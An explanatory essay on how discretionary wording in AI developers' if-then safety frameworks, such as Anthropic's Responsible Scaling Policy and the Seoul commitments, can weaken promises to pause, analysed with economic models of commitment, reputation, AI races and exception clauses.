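# How discretionary wording weakens if-then AI safety commitments

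## What if-then safety policies promise and where judgment enters

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise about models it has not built yet. If a model has capability X, the developer will put safeguard Y in place, and will delay the model if the safeguard is not ready. Several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish such commitments in a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds one. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear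 weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

The commitments are largely voluntary. A few jurisdictions, including California, have begun to require some disclosure about frameworks, but Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether developers follow them. The company that makes a commitment therefore usually interprets it too, so the wording matters a great deal. Discretionary phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" can let the developer decide later what the commitment was supposed to settle in advance.

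### Where the form came from

The idea took shape at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, on 19 September 2023, and its announcement (Anthropic, 2023) credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. A week later, METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which describes in general terms what such a policy should contain: the capabilities that would make further development unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, the tests for early warning signs, the response if protections lag behind, and a way for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word. METR hoped the approach would satisfy both people who feared catastrophe and people who thought that fear premature, since development would halt if tests found danger and continue if they found none. METR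 conceded that this works only if the tests are accurate. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and offered them as a first step towards regulation.

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely following the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered existing models. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the pause pledge as perhaps the most notable part of the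 policy.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks, and on 21 May 2024 sixteen companies from around the world adopted the same approach by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to set thresholds, the capability or risk levels that trigger the "then" part of a commitment, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times and has the companies themselves assess whether the remaining risk is low enough.

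In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, gave two main reasons for adopting if-then commitments. They let companies try out, at small scale, rules that governments might later enforce. They also give developers a schedule, since a company that expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years knows which protections it must have ready by then. Neither reason requires agreement on whether the danger is near. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run.

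These purposes require different degrees of precision. A schedule can work with a fairly vague threshold, because a security team can start hiring without knowing exactly where the threshold lies. A halt needs a clearer threshold, because someone has to decide on a particular day that a particular model may not ship.

### One commitment, from test to pause

Karnofsky's worked example concerns biological and chemical weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and a sufficiently capable model could serve as an expert adviser. His threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes in the Carnegie Endowment paper describe this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant expertise,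 and put the chance of success above 10 percent. He did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

Nobody can run the obvious test, which would give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine and textbooks and see who succeeds, because success would mean releasing a weapon. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or record a human expert advising novices and turn the transcripts into automated questions. The most common tests in 2024 were biology and chemistry questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails them is unlikely to manage the real task, but a pass only removes one reason for thinking the model safe. A model may also score too low because the testers prompted it badly, or too high because it had memorised similar questions.

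Developers allow for such errors by setting tests to trigger early. In 2023, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It planned to set the trigger about sixfold below the level of real concern, so a model that fell just short of the trigger at one test would be at about two thirds of that level at the next.

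Once a test produces a score, the developer must make a threshold finding, which is its decision on whether the model has reached the threshold. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a model triggered the test and the safeguards for the next level were ready, the company would activate them and continue. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to have been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its containment safeguards in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and executives would consider deleting them.

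Karnofsky's commitment calls for two safeguards. Even determined users must be reliably unable to get the dangerous advice from the model, which a developer can check by having specialists attack the system (red-teaming). Terrorists must also be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights. The first safeguard depends on the second, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A developer that cannot provide both should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

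Determining whether a model has crossed a threshold has proved harder than the early proposals allowed for. Anthropic (2026) reported in its account of the policy's third version that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not make a strong case that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Where it could not settle the question, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did the same in 2025.

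### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule because the lawmaker decides in advance what counts as too fast, and checking compliance only requires reading the speedometer. "Drive safely" is a standard because somebody has to decide later what it required, given the road and the weather. The speed limit is easy to check but sometimes wrong, since it forbids 60 on an empty road and permits 50 in fog. A standard can fit every case, but people have to argue about how it applies to each one.

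Anthropic's first policy used both a numerical threshold and a discretionary one to define a single safety level, ASL-3. A model would reach ASL-3 for autonomy if it achieved an aggregate success rate of 50 percent on a list of tasks. It would reach ASL-3 for misuse if access to it would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, which leaves much more to judgment. Even applying the 50 percent threshold takes some judgment, because a model's score varies with how hard the testers work to draw out its best performance.

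The comparison with traffic law is limited because a court decides whether a motorist drove safely, while a developer under a voluntary framework judges its own conduct and has a commercial interest in the result. Standards work tolerably well in many areas of law, but that is weak evidence for how they will work in a document that its own author interprets.

### Five places where discretion can enter

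Discretion first enters in the **definition of the threshold**. Of the two ASL-3 criteria, one uses a number while the other depends on an adverb. Discretion can also enter separately in the **threshold finding**, the decision about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Even a precise threshold does little to constrain a developer that alone chooses the tests and may dismiss an unwelcome result as too cautious.

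Judgment also enters in the **required response**. Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment paper that Google DeepMind's framework at the time listed possible safeguards without assigning them to thresholds, leaving the company to choose case by case. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* names the required safeguards, but if the company cannot implement them at once, it promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic judges what counts as prompt and what level of risk is acceptable.

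**Exceptions**, or escape clauses, let a developer depart from the promised response in stated circumstances. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed a substantial loosening of its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A competitor clause is an escape clause that applies when rivals lack comparable safeguards. How much an escape clause weakens a promise depends partly on what the developer loses by using it. Under METR's 2023 proposal, for example, the developer would have had to admit openly that its work was no longer safe.

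Finally, judgment enters through the **power to amend** the policy. Anthropic's first version required board approval for changes, after consultation with a second governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches, provided that they explained the changes publicly. Companies use this power, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Amendment can undo strictness everywhere else, since even a strict clause does little to bind a developer that can quickly rewrite it.

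An invented clause on biological weapons shows all of this at work. The strict version, with each place marked, might read:

> The threshold is met if novices using the model complete the published laboratory exercise at least twice as often as novices using a search engine (*threshold*). An independent laboratory will measure this, and an unclear result counts as meeting the threshold (*finding*). If the threshold is met, the company will withhold the model and stop training stronger ones until outside specialists have tried for 500 hours to obtain weapons advice from it and failed (*response*). There are no exceptions (*exceptions*). Any change to this clause needs an outside trustee's consent and takes effect after twelve months (*amendment*).

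And the loose version:

> If the model would substantially increase the risk of a biological attack (*threshold*), in the company's overall assessment of the evidence (*finding*), the company will take appropriate steps to reduce the risk, which may include a pause (*response*). It may depart from this clause if other developers lack comparable safeguards (*exceptions*). It will update the clause as its understanding develops (*amendment*).

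Suppose that novices with the model do 2.1 times as well as novices without it. Under the strict clause, the company stops. Under the loose one, it may argue that the exercise was unrealistic, that a doubling is not substantial, that a new filter is an appropriate step, that a rival has released something similar, or that the clause is out of date. Each argument might be reasonable, and any one is enough to let the company continue. If a developer acting in good faith had an 80% chance of keeping to the spirit of the promise on each of these five judgments, independently, it would do so on all five about a third of the time. Real judgments are not independent, since the same commercial pressure affects all of them, so the figure only illustrates how small allowances add up.

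Now suppose the ratio is 1.8, but the biologists who read the transcripts are alarmed. The strict clause requires no action, while the loose one would let the company act on their alarm as a matter of policy.

### What discretion may destroy and what it may save

A strict if-then commitment is an attempt at what economists call a commitment device, an arrangement that removes a future option or penalizes it to ensure that a promise is kept. Its commitment value is how much better off the promiser is when bound than when making the same promise unbound. An AI developer might gain regulators' trust, or rivals might match its restraint because they believe in it. But when the threshold is reached, the company has an expensive model close to release and may no longer want to carry out the plan that was best to announce. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Discretionary wording lets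 the company reconsider at that point. If the thesis is right, a framework full of judgment calls has little commitment value, however sincere its authors were.

The main objection to fixed promises is that they bind developers to the wrong actions. Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment paper that many tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A strict promise may also require something impossible. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which says its own highest security standard for model weights, meant to protect against the most capable state attackers, is not currently achievable. And if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the world may be no safer.

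Strict commitments can also distort a company's judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, relays Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. On this account, a rigid response moves discretion to the decision about whether the threshold has been crossed, where outsiders can see less of it. Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. They also grant that the pause pledge had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation.

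These objections justify discretion more in some of the five places than in others. Poor tests are a good reason to let a developer revise its tests, but a much weaker reason to leave the response open. Uncertainty about a finding does not always call for judgment either, since a policy can specify in advance that an unclear result counts as crossing the threshold. Anthropic in effect followed that default with its ASL-3 safeguards, at a cost it describes as reasonable. The default costs far more when the required response is a pause of unknown length, which is also where the arguments for binding the developer and for leaving it free are both strongest.

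## Why a developer may later want to break its promise to pause

A developer can benefit from a promise to pause long before it has to keep it. When the company publishes the promise, regulators may hold off, cautious customers may sign contracts, and rivals may match its restraint. The company has to pause only later, perhaps years later, if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. By then it already has the contracts, and pausing will not win them again. Breaking the promise can therefore look best to the same executives who sincerely made it, even if nothing unforeseen has happened.

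### Plans that their own makers abandon

Economists first studied the problem in a single person. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone who makes the best possible plan for spending a fixed sum over time and can reconsider it later. He found that the person will generally abandon the plan even if their future wishes and means turn out exactly as expected.

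People may abandon their earlier plans because they give a date more weight, relative to later dates, as it comes closer. Suppose someone counts today's pleasures and pains in full and everything later at half. A job that takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit the day after looks worth doing next week, because the effort counts as 3 and the benefit as 5. When the day comes, the effort counts as 6 and the benefit still counts as 5, so the person puts the job off. Strotz showed that plans survive reconsideration only if the person discounts the future at a constant rate, so that a date *t* years away has the weight *k*<sup>*t*</sup> for some fixed *k*. The relative weight of two future dates then stays the same as both approach.

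A person who sees the problem coming can adopt a commitment device, which Strotz called precommitment. He observed that people will even pay to bind themselves. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. The alternative is to choose the best plan that the person will actually follow, instead of the ideal one. Strotz was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes them willing to pay to keep their options open too. A developer that doubts whether its tests will still make sense in two years has the same reason to hesitate before binding itself.

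Binding oneself can also change what other people do. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that weakness is often strength in bargaining. He later recalled the book's claim, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy that sees the smoke may withdraw. The tactic fails if the enemy does not notice the fire or suspects there is a second bridge.

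*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) found the same inconsistency in government policy without assuming Strotz's uneven discounting. It argued that people act now on what they expect the government to do later. A government with discretion is free to choose the right policy when the time comes, but people have no reason to count on that policy beforehand. This answered the objection that a government with discretion can always adopt a desirable policy, which had seemed decisive until then, according to Fischer's (1988) survey of monetary rules. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) described discretion as a kind of rule that offers no guarantees about the government's future behaviour.

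Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. If people were sure that the government would never build dams there, they would live elsewhere. But people know that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the expense, so they build there and the government then builds the dams. Patent policy has the same problem. Inventors invest because they expect protection, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it.

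The mathematics shows exactly what the later decision leaves out. In a model with two periods, people make decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂, the government sets policies *g*₁ and *g*₂, and everyone agrees on an objective *S* that depends on all four. The functions *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe how people respond to policy. A government that decides afresh in the second period takes *x*₁ as given and adjusts *g*₂ until a further small change would not help:

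∂*S*/∂*g*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*g*₂) = 0

A government that could settle *g*₂ in advance would also count its effect on the first period, because people choose *x*₁ with *g*₂ in mind. Its condition has one more term:

∂*S*/∂*g*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*g*₂) + (∂*X*₁/∂*g*₂) [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0

The added term is the value of influencing people's early decisions. It disappears in the second period because people have already made those decisions. For an AI developer, *x*₁ stands for what regulators, customers and rivals do when they hear the promise, and *g*₂ stands for the pause.

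Kydland and Prescott stressed that the problem arises even when the later government takes the whole future into account. Their case for limiting policymakers' discretion also did not assume that policymakers are "stupid or evil". Similarly, evidence that a developer's executives are honest and far-sighted does not show that they will still want to pause when the threshold is reached.

### A worked example

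For illustration, suppose a developer gains 8 at the start if outsiders believe its promise to pause. There is a 0.5 chance that it will later reach a threshold without the required safeguards. If it does, it can either pause and lose *c* or break the promise. Breaking the promise loses it 3 in reputation if outsiders believed the promise, and nothing if they didn't. Outsiders know all these numbers, so they believe the promise only if they can see that the developer will keep it.

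If the developer would lose 2 by pausing, it will pause, because it would lose 3 by breaking the promise. Outsiders work this out and believe the promise. The promise is worth 7 (8 minus half of 2), and a binding contract would add nothing.

If the developer would lose 5 by pausing but only 3 in reputation by breaking its promise, it would rather break the promise. Outsiders work this out in advance, so the developer gains nothing by making the promise. A binding promise would be worth 8 minus half of 5, or 5.5. The developer is therefore better off binding itself, even though breaking the promise would be in its interest when the time came to pause.

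| Cost of pausing | What an unbound developer would do | Value of the unbound promise | Value of the binding promise | Commitment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pause | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | Continue | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 12 | Continue | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | Continue | 0 | −2 | −2 |

At a cost of 16, the binding promise is worth exactly zero, and above that the developer would not bind itself at all.

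The developer would do better still with a promise that outsiders wrongly believed. At a pausing cost of 5, such a promise would be worth 8 minus half of 3, or 6.5, which is more than the binding promise brings. At a cost of 12, the gap is much wider, with 6.5 for the false promise against 2 for the binding one. A company under heavy pressure would therefore like a promise that sounds stricter than it is. This works only as long as outsiders cannot tell the difference, and those who know about the incentive may start to distrust strict promises as well.

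The example assumes that outsiders know how much a developer would lose by pausing. Real regulators have to guess, so they might trust a non-binding promise more or less than it deserves.

### How far reputation can replace binding

In the example, reputation alone is enough to make the developer pause at a pausing cost of 2, but it doesn't affect the decision at a cost of 5. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found a similar limit on reputation for a central bank that promises low inflation. Firms and workers set prices and wages according to the inflation they expect. If the bank then creates more inflation than they expected, employment rises for a while and the government's debts shrink in real terms, so the bank is tempted to break its promise.

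Barro and Gordon gave the bank a cost in each period of

*z* = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − π<sup>e</sup>)

where π is actual inflation, π<sup>e</sup> is expected inflation, *a* measures the harm from inflation and *b* measures the benefit of a surprise. A bank with discretion takes expectations as given and chooses inflation of *b*/*a*. People expect this, so there is no surprise, and the bank is left with a cost of *b*²/2*a*. If a rule could bind the bank to zero inflation, the cost would be zero. But if people expect zero, the bank can gain *b*²/2*a* by cheating.

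What might stop it is the loss of trust. Barro and Gordon assumed that after one breach people expect the high, discretionary inflation rate for one period and then trust the bank again. That punishment also costs *b*²/2*a*, but it comes a period later, so the bank multiplies it by a discount factor *q* that is less than one. The gain from cheating is therefore always larger than the punishment, and in this model reputation alone cannot sustain the ideal rule. It can sustain a weaker one. The lowest inflation rate that the bank can credibly promise is

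π = (*b*/*a*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*)

This is about 5 percent of the inflation rate under discretion if *q* is 0.9, and a third of it if *q* is 0.5. The policy a bank can promise ranges from nearly ideal, if the bank is patient, to little more than what it would have done anyway, if it is impatient.

The formula also shows when reputation is likely to fail. Wars and recessions make surprise inflation more valuable, and Barro and Gordon expected a war to lower *q* as well, which raises the lowest inflation rate that people will believe. For an AI developer, a close race might have both effects. A launch is worth more when a rival is weeks behind, and if executives think the winner of the next round will dominate the market permanently, they may see little future benefit in a good reputation. A developer may also face its most expensive pause only once, whereas Barro and Gordon's central bank deals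 with the same public every period.

A promise is easier to enforce when lost trust returns slowly. If the bank could restore its reputation at once, the threat of losing it would not deter the bank from breaking its promise. In the basic model, a permanent loss of trust works best. Barro and Gordon noted that this changes if inflation depends partly on luck, because people would then sometimes punish a bank that had kept its word. The best punishment would then probably be temporary. Similarly, when an AI developer revises a safety test, outsiders may not know whether it did so because the test was faulty or because a deadline was close.

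A large enough loss of reputation can make a developer keep its promise, just as a binding contract would. If the developer in the example stood to lose 6 in reputation instead of 3, it would pause without a contract even when pausing meant a loss of 5, and its promise would be worth the same 5.5 as the binding one. Clear wording can increase the loss from breaking a promise. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. If vague wording let the developer deny that it had broken its promise, so that it lost only 1 in reputation, it would continue even when pausing meant a loss of only 2, and a promise that was worth 7 would be worth nothing.

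Kydland and Prescott also suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having new monetary and fiscal rules take effect two years after Congress passes them. Two years is a long time in AI development, and a mistaken safeguard could do real harm before it could be changed. But a delay, unlike reputation, still constrains the company when it has stopped caring what outsiders think. It also lets the company improve the rule for later models.

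### Whether competition makes binding more valuable

In the example, fiercer competition makes a binding commitment more valuable only up to a point. Suppose competition increases the developer's loss from pausing because rivals catch up in the meantime. While that loss is below 3, binding adds no value because reputation is enough to make the developer keep its promise. Just above 3, reputation is no longer enough, and the value of binding jumps to about 6.5. It then falls by half a unit for every unit that competition adds to the loss, reaching zero at 16.

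Competition may also leave less time to prepare safeguards. If the chance of reaching the threshold unprepared rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the developer will refuse to bind itself at any pausing cost above 10, and at a cost of 12 the binding promise is worth −1.6. But a frightening race might make governments value restraint more. If belief in the promise were worth 12 instead of 8, and the chance stayed at 0.5, the developer would bind itself at any pausing cost up to 24. Theory alone cannot establish which effect is larger.

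The company also signs before it knows how much a pause will cost. Suppose that 2 and 20 seem equally likely at that point. The average is 11, and the company expects to have to pause half the time, so the binding promise is worth 8 minus 5.5, or 2.5. The company is right to sign, but it will regret signing if the threshold is reached when pausing costs 20. Strotz wrote that people should expect to regret a precommitment at some point, because otherwise it would have had no purpose. Later regret is therefore weak evidence that the promise was a mistake, although a cost of 20 also explains why companies want escape clauses.

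These values count only the developer's gains and losses. A reckless release might harm the public by far more than 20, but a company that considers only its own interests would still decline to promise a pause. Developers are then least likely to make a voluntary promise when they would be most tempted to continue, and only a law could require the pause.

### The developer's later self and its rivals

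The problem so far has been a conflict between what a developer promises and what it later wants. Developers also have a collective action problem, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People often confuse the two problems because in both a company fails to pause, but they have different remedies.

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, are both close to a dangerous threshold. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 4. If both continue, each gets 1, because the danger threatens them both. If only one continues, it takes the market and gets 6, while the other gets 0. A does better by continuing whatever B does, since it gets 6 instead of 4 if B pauses and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 4 if both had paused.

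Each company would have made the same choice a year earlier, so binding A to its original plan would achieve nothing. If A instead binds itself to pause no matter what, B still continues. A's payoff drops from 1 to 0, B's rises from 1 to 6, and the world gets one dangerous model instead of two. The public may benefit, but the benefit could be small if the danger comes mainly from the first such model. Anthropic later used a version of this argument to justify changing its pause pledge.

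Schelling's burnt bridge does not help A either. An army that has burned the bridge behind it cannot retreat, which gives its enemy a reason to withdraw. But when a developer cannot advance, its rival has a reason to hurry.

The value of a binding promise depends heavily on how rivals respond. In the earlier example, suppose that 3 of the 8 units the developer gains from being believed come from customers and regulators, and 5 come from rivals who match its restraint. If the rivals ignore the promise, only the 3 units are left. If pausing loses the developer 5 units, the binding promise is then worth 0.5 units instead of 5.5, and if pausing loses it more than 6, the developer would not make the promise. Binding still resolves the developer's conflict with its later self, but the developer gains much less from it.

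### What models of an AI race add

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be very powerful. As the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* explains, each team has a given level of capability and can work faster by relaxing its safety precautions. The first to finish gets a disproportionate share of the benefits. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice, and found that extra teams and extra enmity between teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about each other.

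A simple model of a race between two teams shows how enmity can lead developers to cut safety. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and both teams know that the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability. If each team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, the team behind will cut its safety level to 0 to try to win. To stay ahead, the leader must then lower its own safety level to 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

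Now suppose that each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 0.6. The leader can raise its safety level to 0.5. To overtake it, the other team would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3, which would give it a 0.3 chance of a safe win. It does just as well by staying behind, because a 0.5 chance of something worth 0.6 is also worth 0.3. In this example, if the leader promised a safety level above 0.5, the other team would take the lead with a safety level of about 0.3.

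*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes promises in its model of an AI race. Two teams race through many rounds of development, about 100 in the simulations. In each round, a team either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they finish together. A team that has skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than assuming that teams calculate their best strategy.

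Without promises, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster and on how much faster careless teams move. Suppose they move 1.5 times as fast. If the risk is below about 33 percent, both teams do better when neither takes precautions, because the extra speed outweighs the occasional disaster. If the risk is above about 78 percent, carelessness is dangerous enough that the population becomes careful without intervention. Between these figures, everyone would be better off if all took precautions, but the population drifts towards skipping them. Han and colleagues found that intervention is needed only in this middle range, where teams face a collective action problem.

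Punishing every team that skips precautions can work when the risk is in the middle range. But if punishment is effective and demands little of the punisher, it also discourages fast development where the risk is low, which Han and colleagues count as a loss. They therefore let teams first promise to take precautions. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team then breaks it, the other team or an outside institution slows that team down as a penalty. A team that declines to promise can skip precautions without penalty.

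In much of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to promise to be careful, keep the promise if the other team had promised too, punish a partner who cheated, and skip precautions if the other team refused to promise. This made careful development considerably more common in the middle range than punishment alone did, and it left low-risk innovation undisturbed. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams made promises they did not intend to keep. Smaller penalties from an outside institution also had weaker effects in the middle range.

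These results support promises backed by sanctions, which voluntary safety frameworks mostly lack. The model also leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. A disaster wipes out only the careless team's gains, so "better for everyone" means better for the two competitors. If harm to the public counted, precautions would be worth taking at risks well below 33 percent, but developers would be tempted to skip them at the same risks as before. Private and public interests would therefore conflict over a wider range of risks than Han and colleagues' figures suggest. Imitation in a population of 100 is also a loose model of a few companies that study each other's plans closely.

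### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer can make its promise conditional on what its rivals do. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI developers' commitments, recommended this for measures that would be good if every leading lab took them but burdensome and ineffective if only one did. Under its proposal, each lab would commit to act if assured that all the others would too, and would explain how it could get that assurance.

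In the game between A and B, such a promise changes B's choice. Suppose A commits to pause if B pauses and to continue if B continues. B can no longer get 6 by continuing alone. It can pause and get 4, or continue and get 1, so it pauses. A then pauses too, and both are better off than if both had continued.

But once B has paused, A would get 6 by continuing and only 4 by keeping its promise. B can foresee this, and will not pause unless something holds A to the promise. A conditional promise therefore solves the collective action problem only if reputation or outside enforcement has already dealt with time inconsistency. In the model of Han and colleagues, the penalty for cheats holds developers to their promises.

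Companies must also be able to check the condition. B must be able to see what A has committed to, and A must be able to see whether B has really paused, which is difficult when training takes place in private data centres. *Racing to the Precipice* gives some reason to be careful about what companies disclose. Proof that a rival's safeguards are in place would help a conditional promise work, but details of how close its next model is might speed up the race. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because a company that announces a pause at a dangerous threshold also reveals how capable its model is.

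A joint pause is harder to secure when it depends on more developers. If a developer has five rivals, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of joining, all five will join only about 59 percent of the time. If the promise requires all five to join, a single holdout releases the rest. A condition that only the three closest competitors join would be easier to meet, but those who pause would then have to accept that another developer is continuing its work.

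A conditional promise ("we will pause if our rivals do") looks much like a competitor clause ("we will pause unless a rival continues"), since both describe the same conduct when everyone knows what the rivals are doing. When nobody is sure, a company that has promised to pause only once it has assurance about its rivals may carry on until it gets that assurance, but a company with a competitor clause has to pause until it can show that a rival is continuing without comparable safeguards.

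## What theory says about exceptions and judgment calls

A developer that fears it will regret a strict promise to pause could promise to pause in ordinary cases but allow exceptions in extraordinary ones. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1980s, mostly for central banks and trade treaties. In their models, an exception can make a promise more valuable or make it worthless, depending largely on what a party loses by using the exception and who can check its reasons.

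### Rules with a price for breaking them

Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, considered monetary policy when nobody knows exactly how the economy works or how likely shocks are. A central bank could wait until it had learned enough to write a rule for a rare shock, but waiting does damage. If the bank is also tempted to break its promises, Flood and Isard found it attractive to combine some discretion with a simple rule that outsiders can verify.

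The bank may then be tempted to call every year exceptional. One remedy is to attach a penalty to departing from the rule. For example, a government can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keep the right to dismiss that banker but face a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times the penalty deters the government, so the banker keeps inflation low. In a severe slump the government would accept the penalty, so the banker eases policy enough to keep the job. An AI company could similarly appoint a safety board stricter than its executives, and let the executives overrule the board only if they accept a penalty.

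The earlier example of a developer's promise can show how large the penalty should be. The developer gains 8 if outsiders believe its promise, and it has a 0.5 chance of reaching a threshold without the required safeguards. Suppose it would then lose 5 by pausing in 80 percent of cases and 30 in the other 20 percent, perhaps because a rival is about to take the market. Outsiders know these odds but cannot tell which case has come up. They value the promise in proportion to the pauses they expect, so a promise they expect the developer to keep in 80 percent of cases brings it 6.4. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2000) also treats credibility as a matter of degree, measured by the known probability that a central bank will abandon its plan.

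A binding promise without exceptions is worth 3 to the developer, which gains the full 8 but loses an expected 5 from pausing, half the average pause cost of 10. If the exception cost nothing to use, the developer would never pause and nobody would believe the promise, so the promise would be worth 0. In the other rows of the table, the developer loses an invocation cost whenever it uses the exception.

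| Terms of the promise | If pausing costs 5 | If pausing costs 30 | Gain from belief | Expected loss | Value of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | Pause | Pause | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Free exception | Continue | Continue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exception costing 4 | Continue | Continue | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Exception costing 10 | Pause | Continue | 6.4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Exception costing 20 | Pause | Continue | 6.4 | 4 | 2.4 |
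| Exception costing 35 | Pause | Pause | 8 | 5 | 3 |

An exception that carries a loss of 4 is worse than one that carries none. The loss is still smaller than the loss from any pause, so the developer always uses the exception and gets no credit for the promise, but now it takes a loss each time. An exception that carries a loss of 10 does better than the strict promise because the developer pauses when the loss from pausing is 5 and uses the exception when that loss would be 30.

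The value of the promise jumps from about −2.5 to 3.9 as the cost of invoking the exception rises past 5, which is the cost of an ordinary pause. The value then falls slowly, and the exception beats the strict promise only while invoking it costs less than 14. Someone who drafts such a clause without knowing exactly what a pause will cost should therefore err toward a higher invocation cost. If an ordinary pause turned out to cost 7 instead of 5, an invocation cost of 6 would make the promise worth −3, while a cost of 10 would leave it worth 2.6.

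### What outsiders cannot see

The developer has to pay for using the exception only because outsiders cannot tell an expensive pause from an ordinary one. If they could, the promise could require a pause in ordinary cases and waive it in expensive ones. The developer would gain 6.4 from being believed and lose 2 on average from pausing, so the promise would be worth 4.4.

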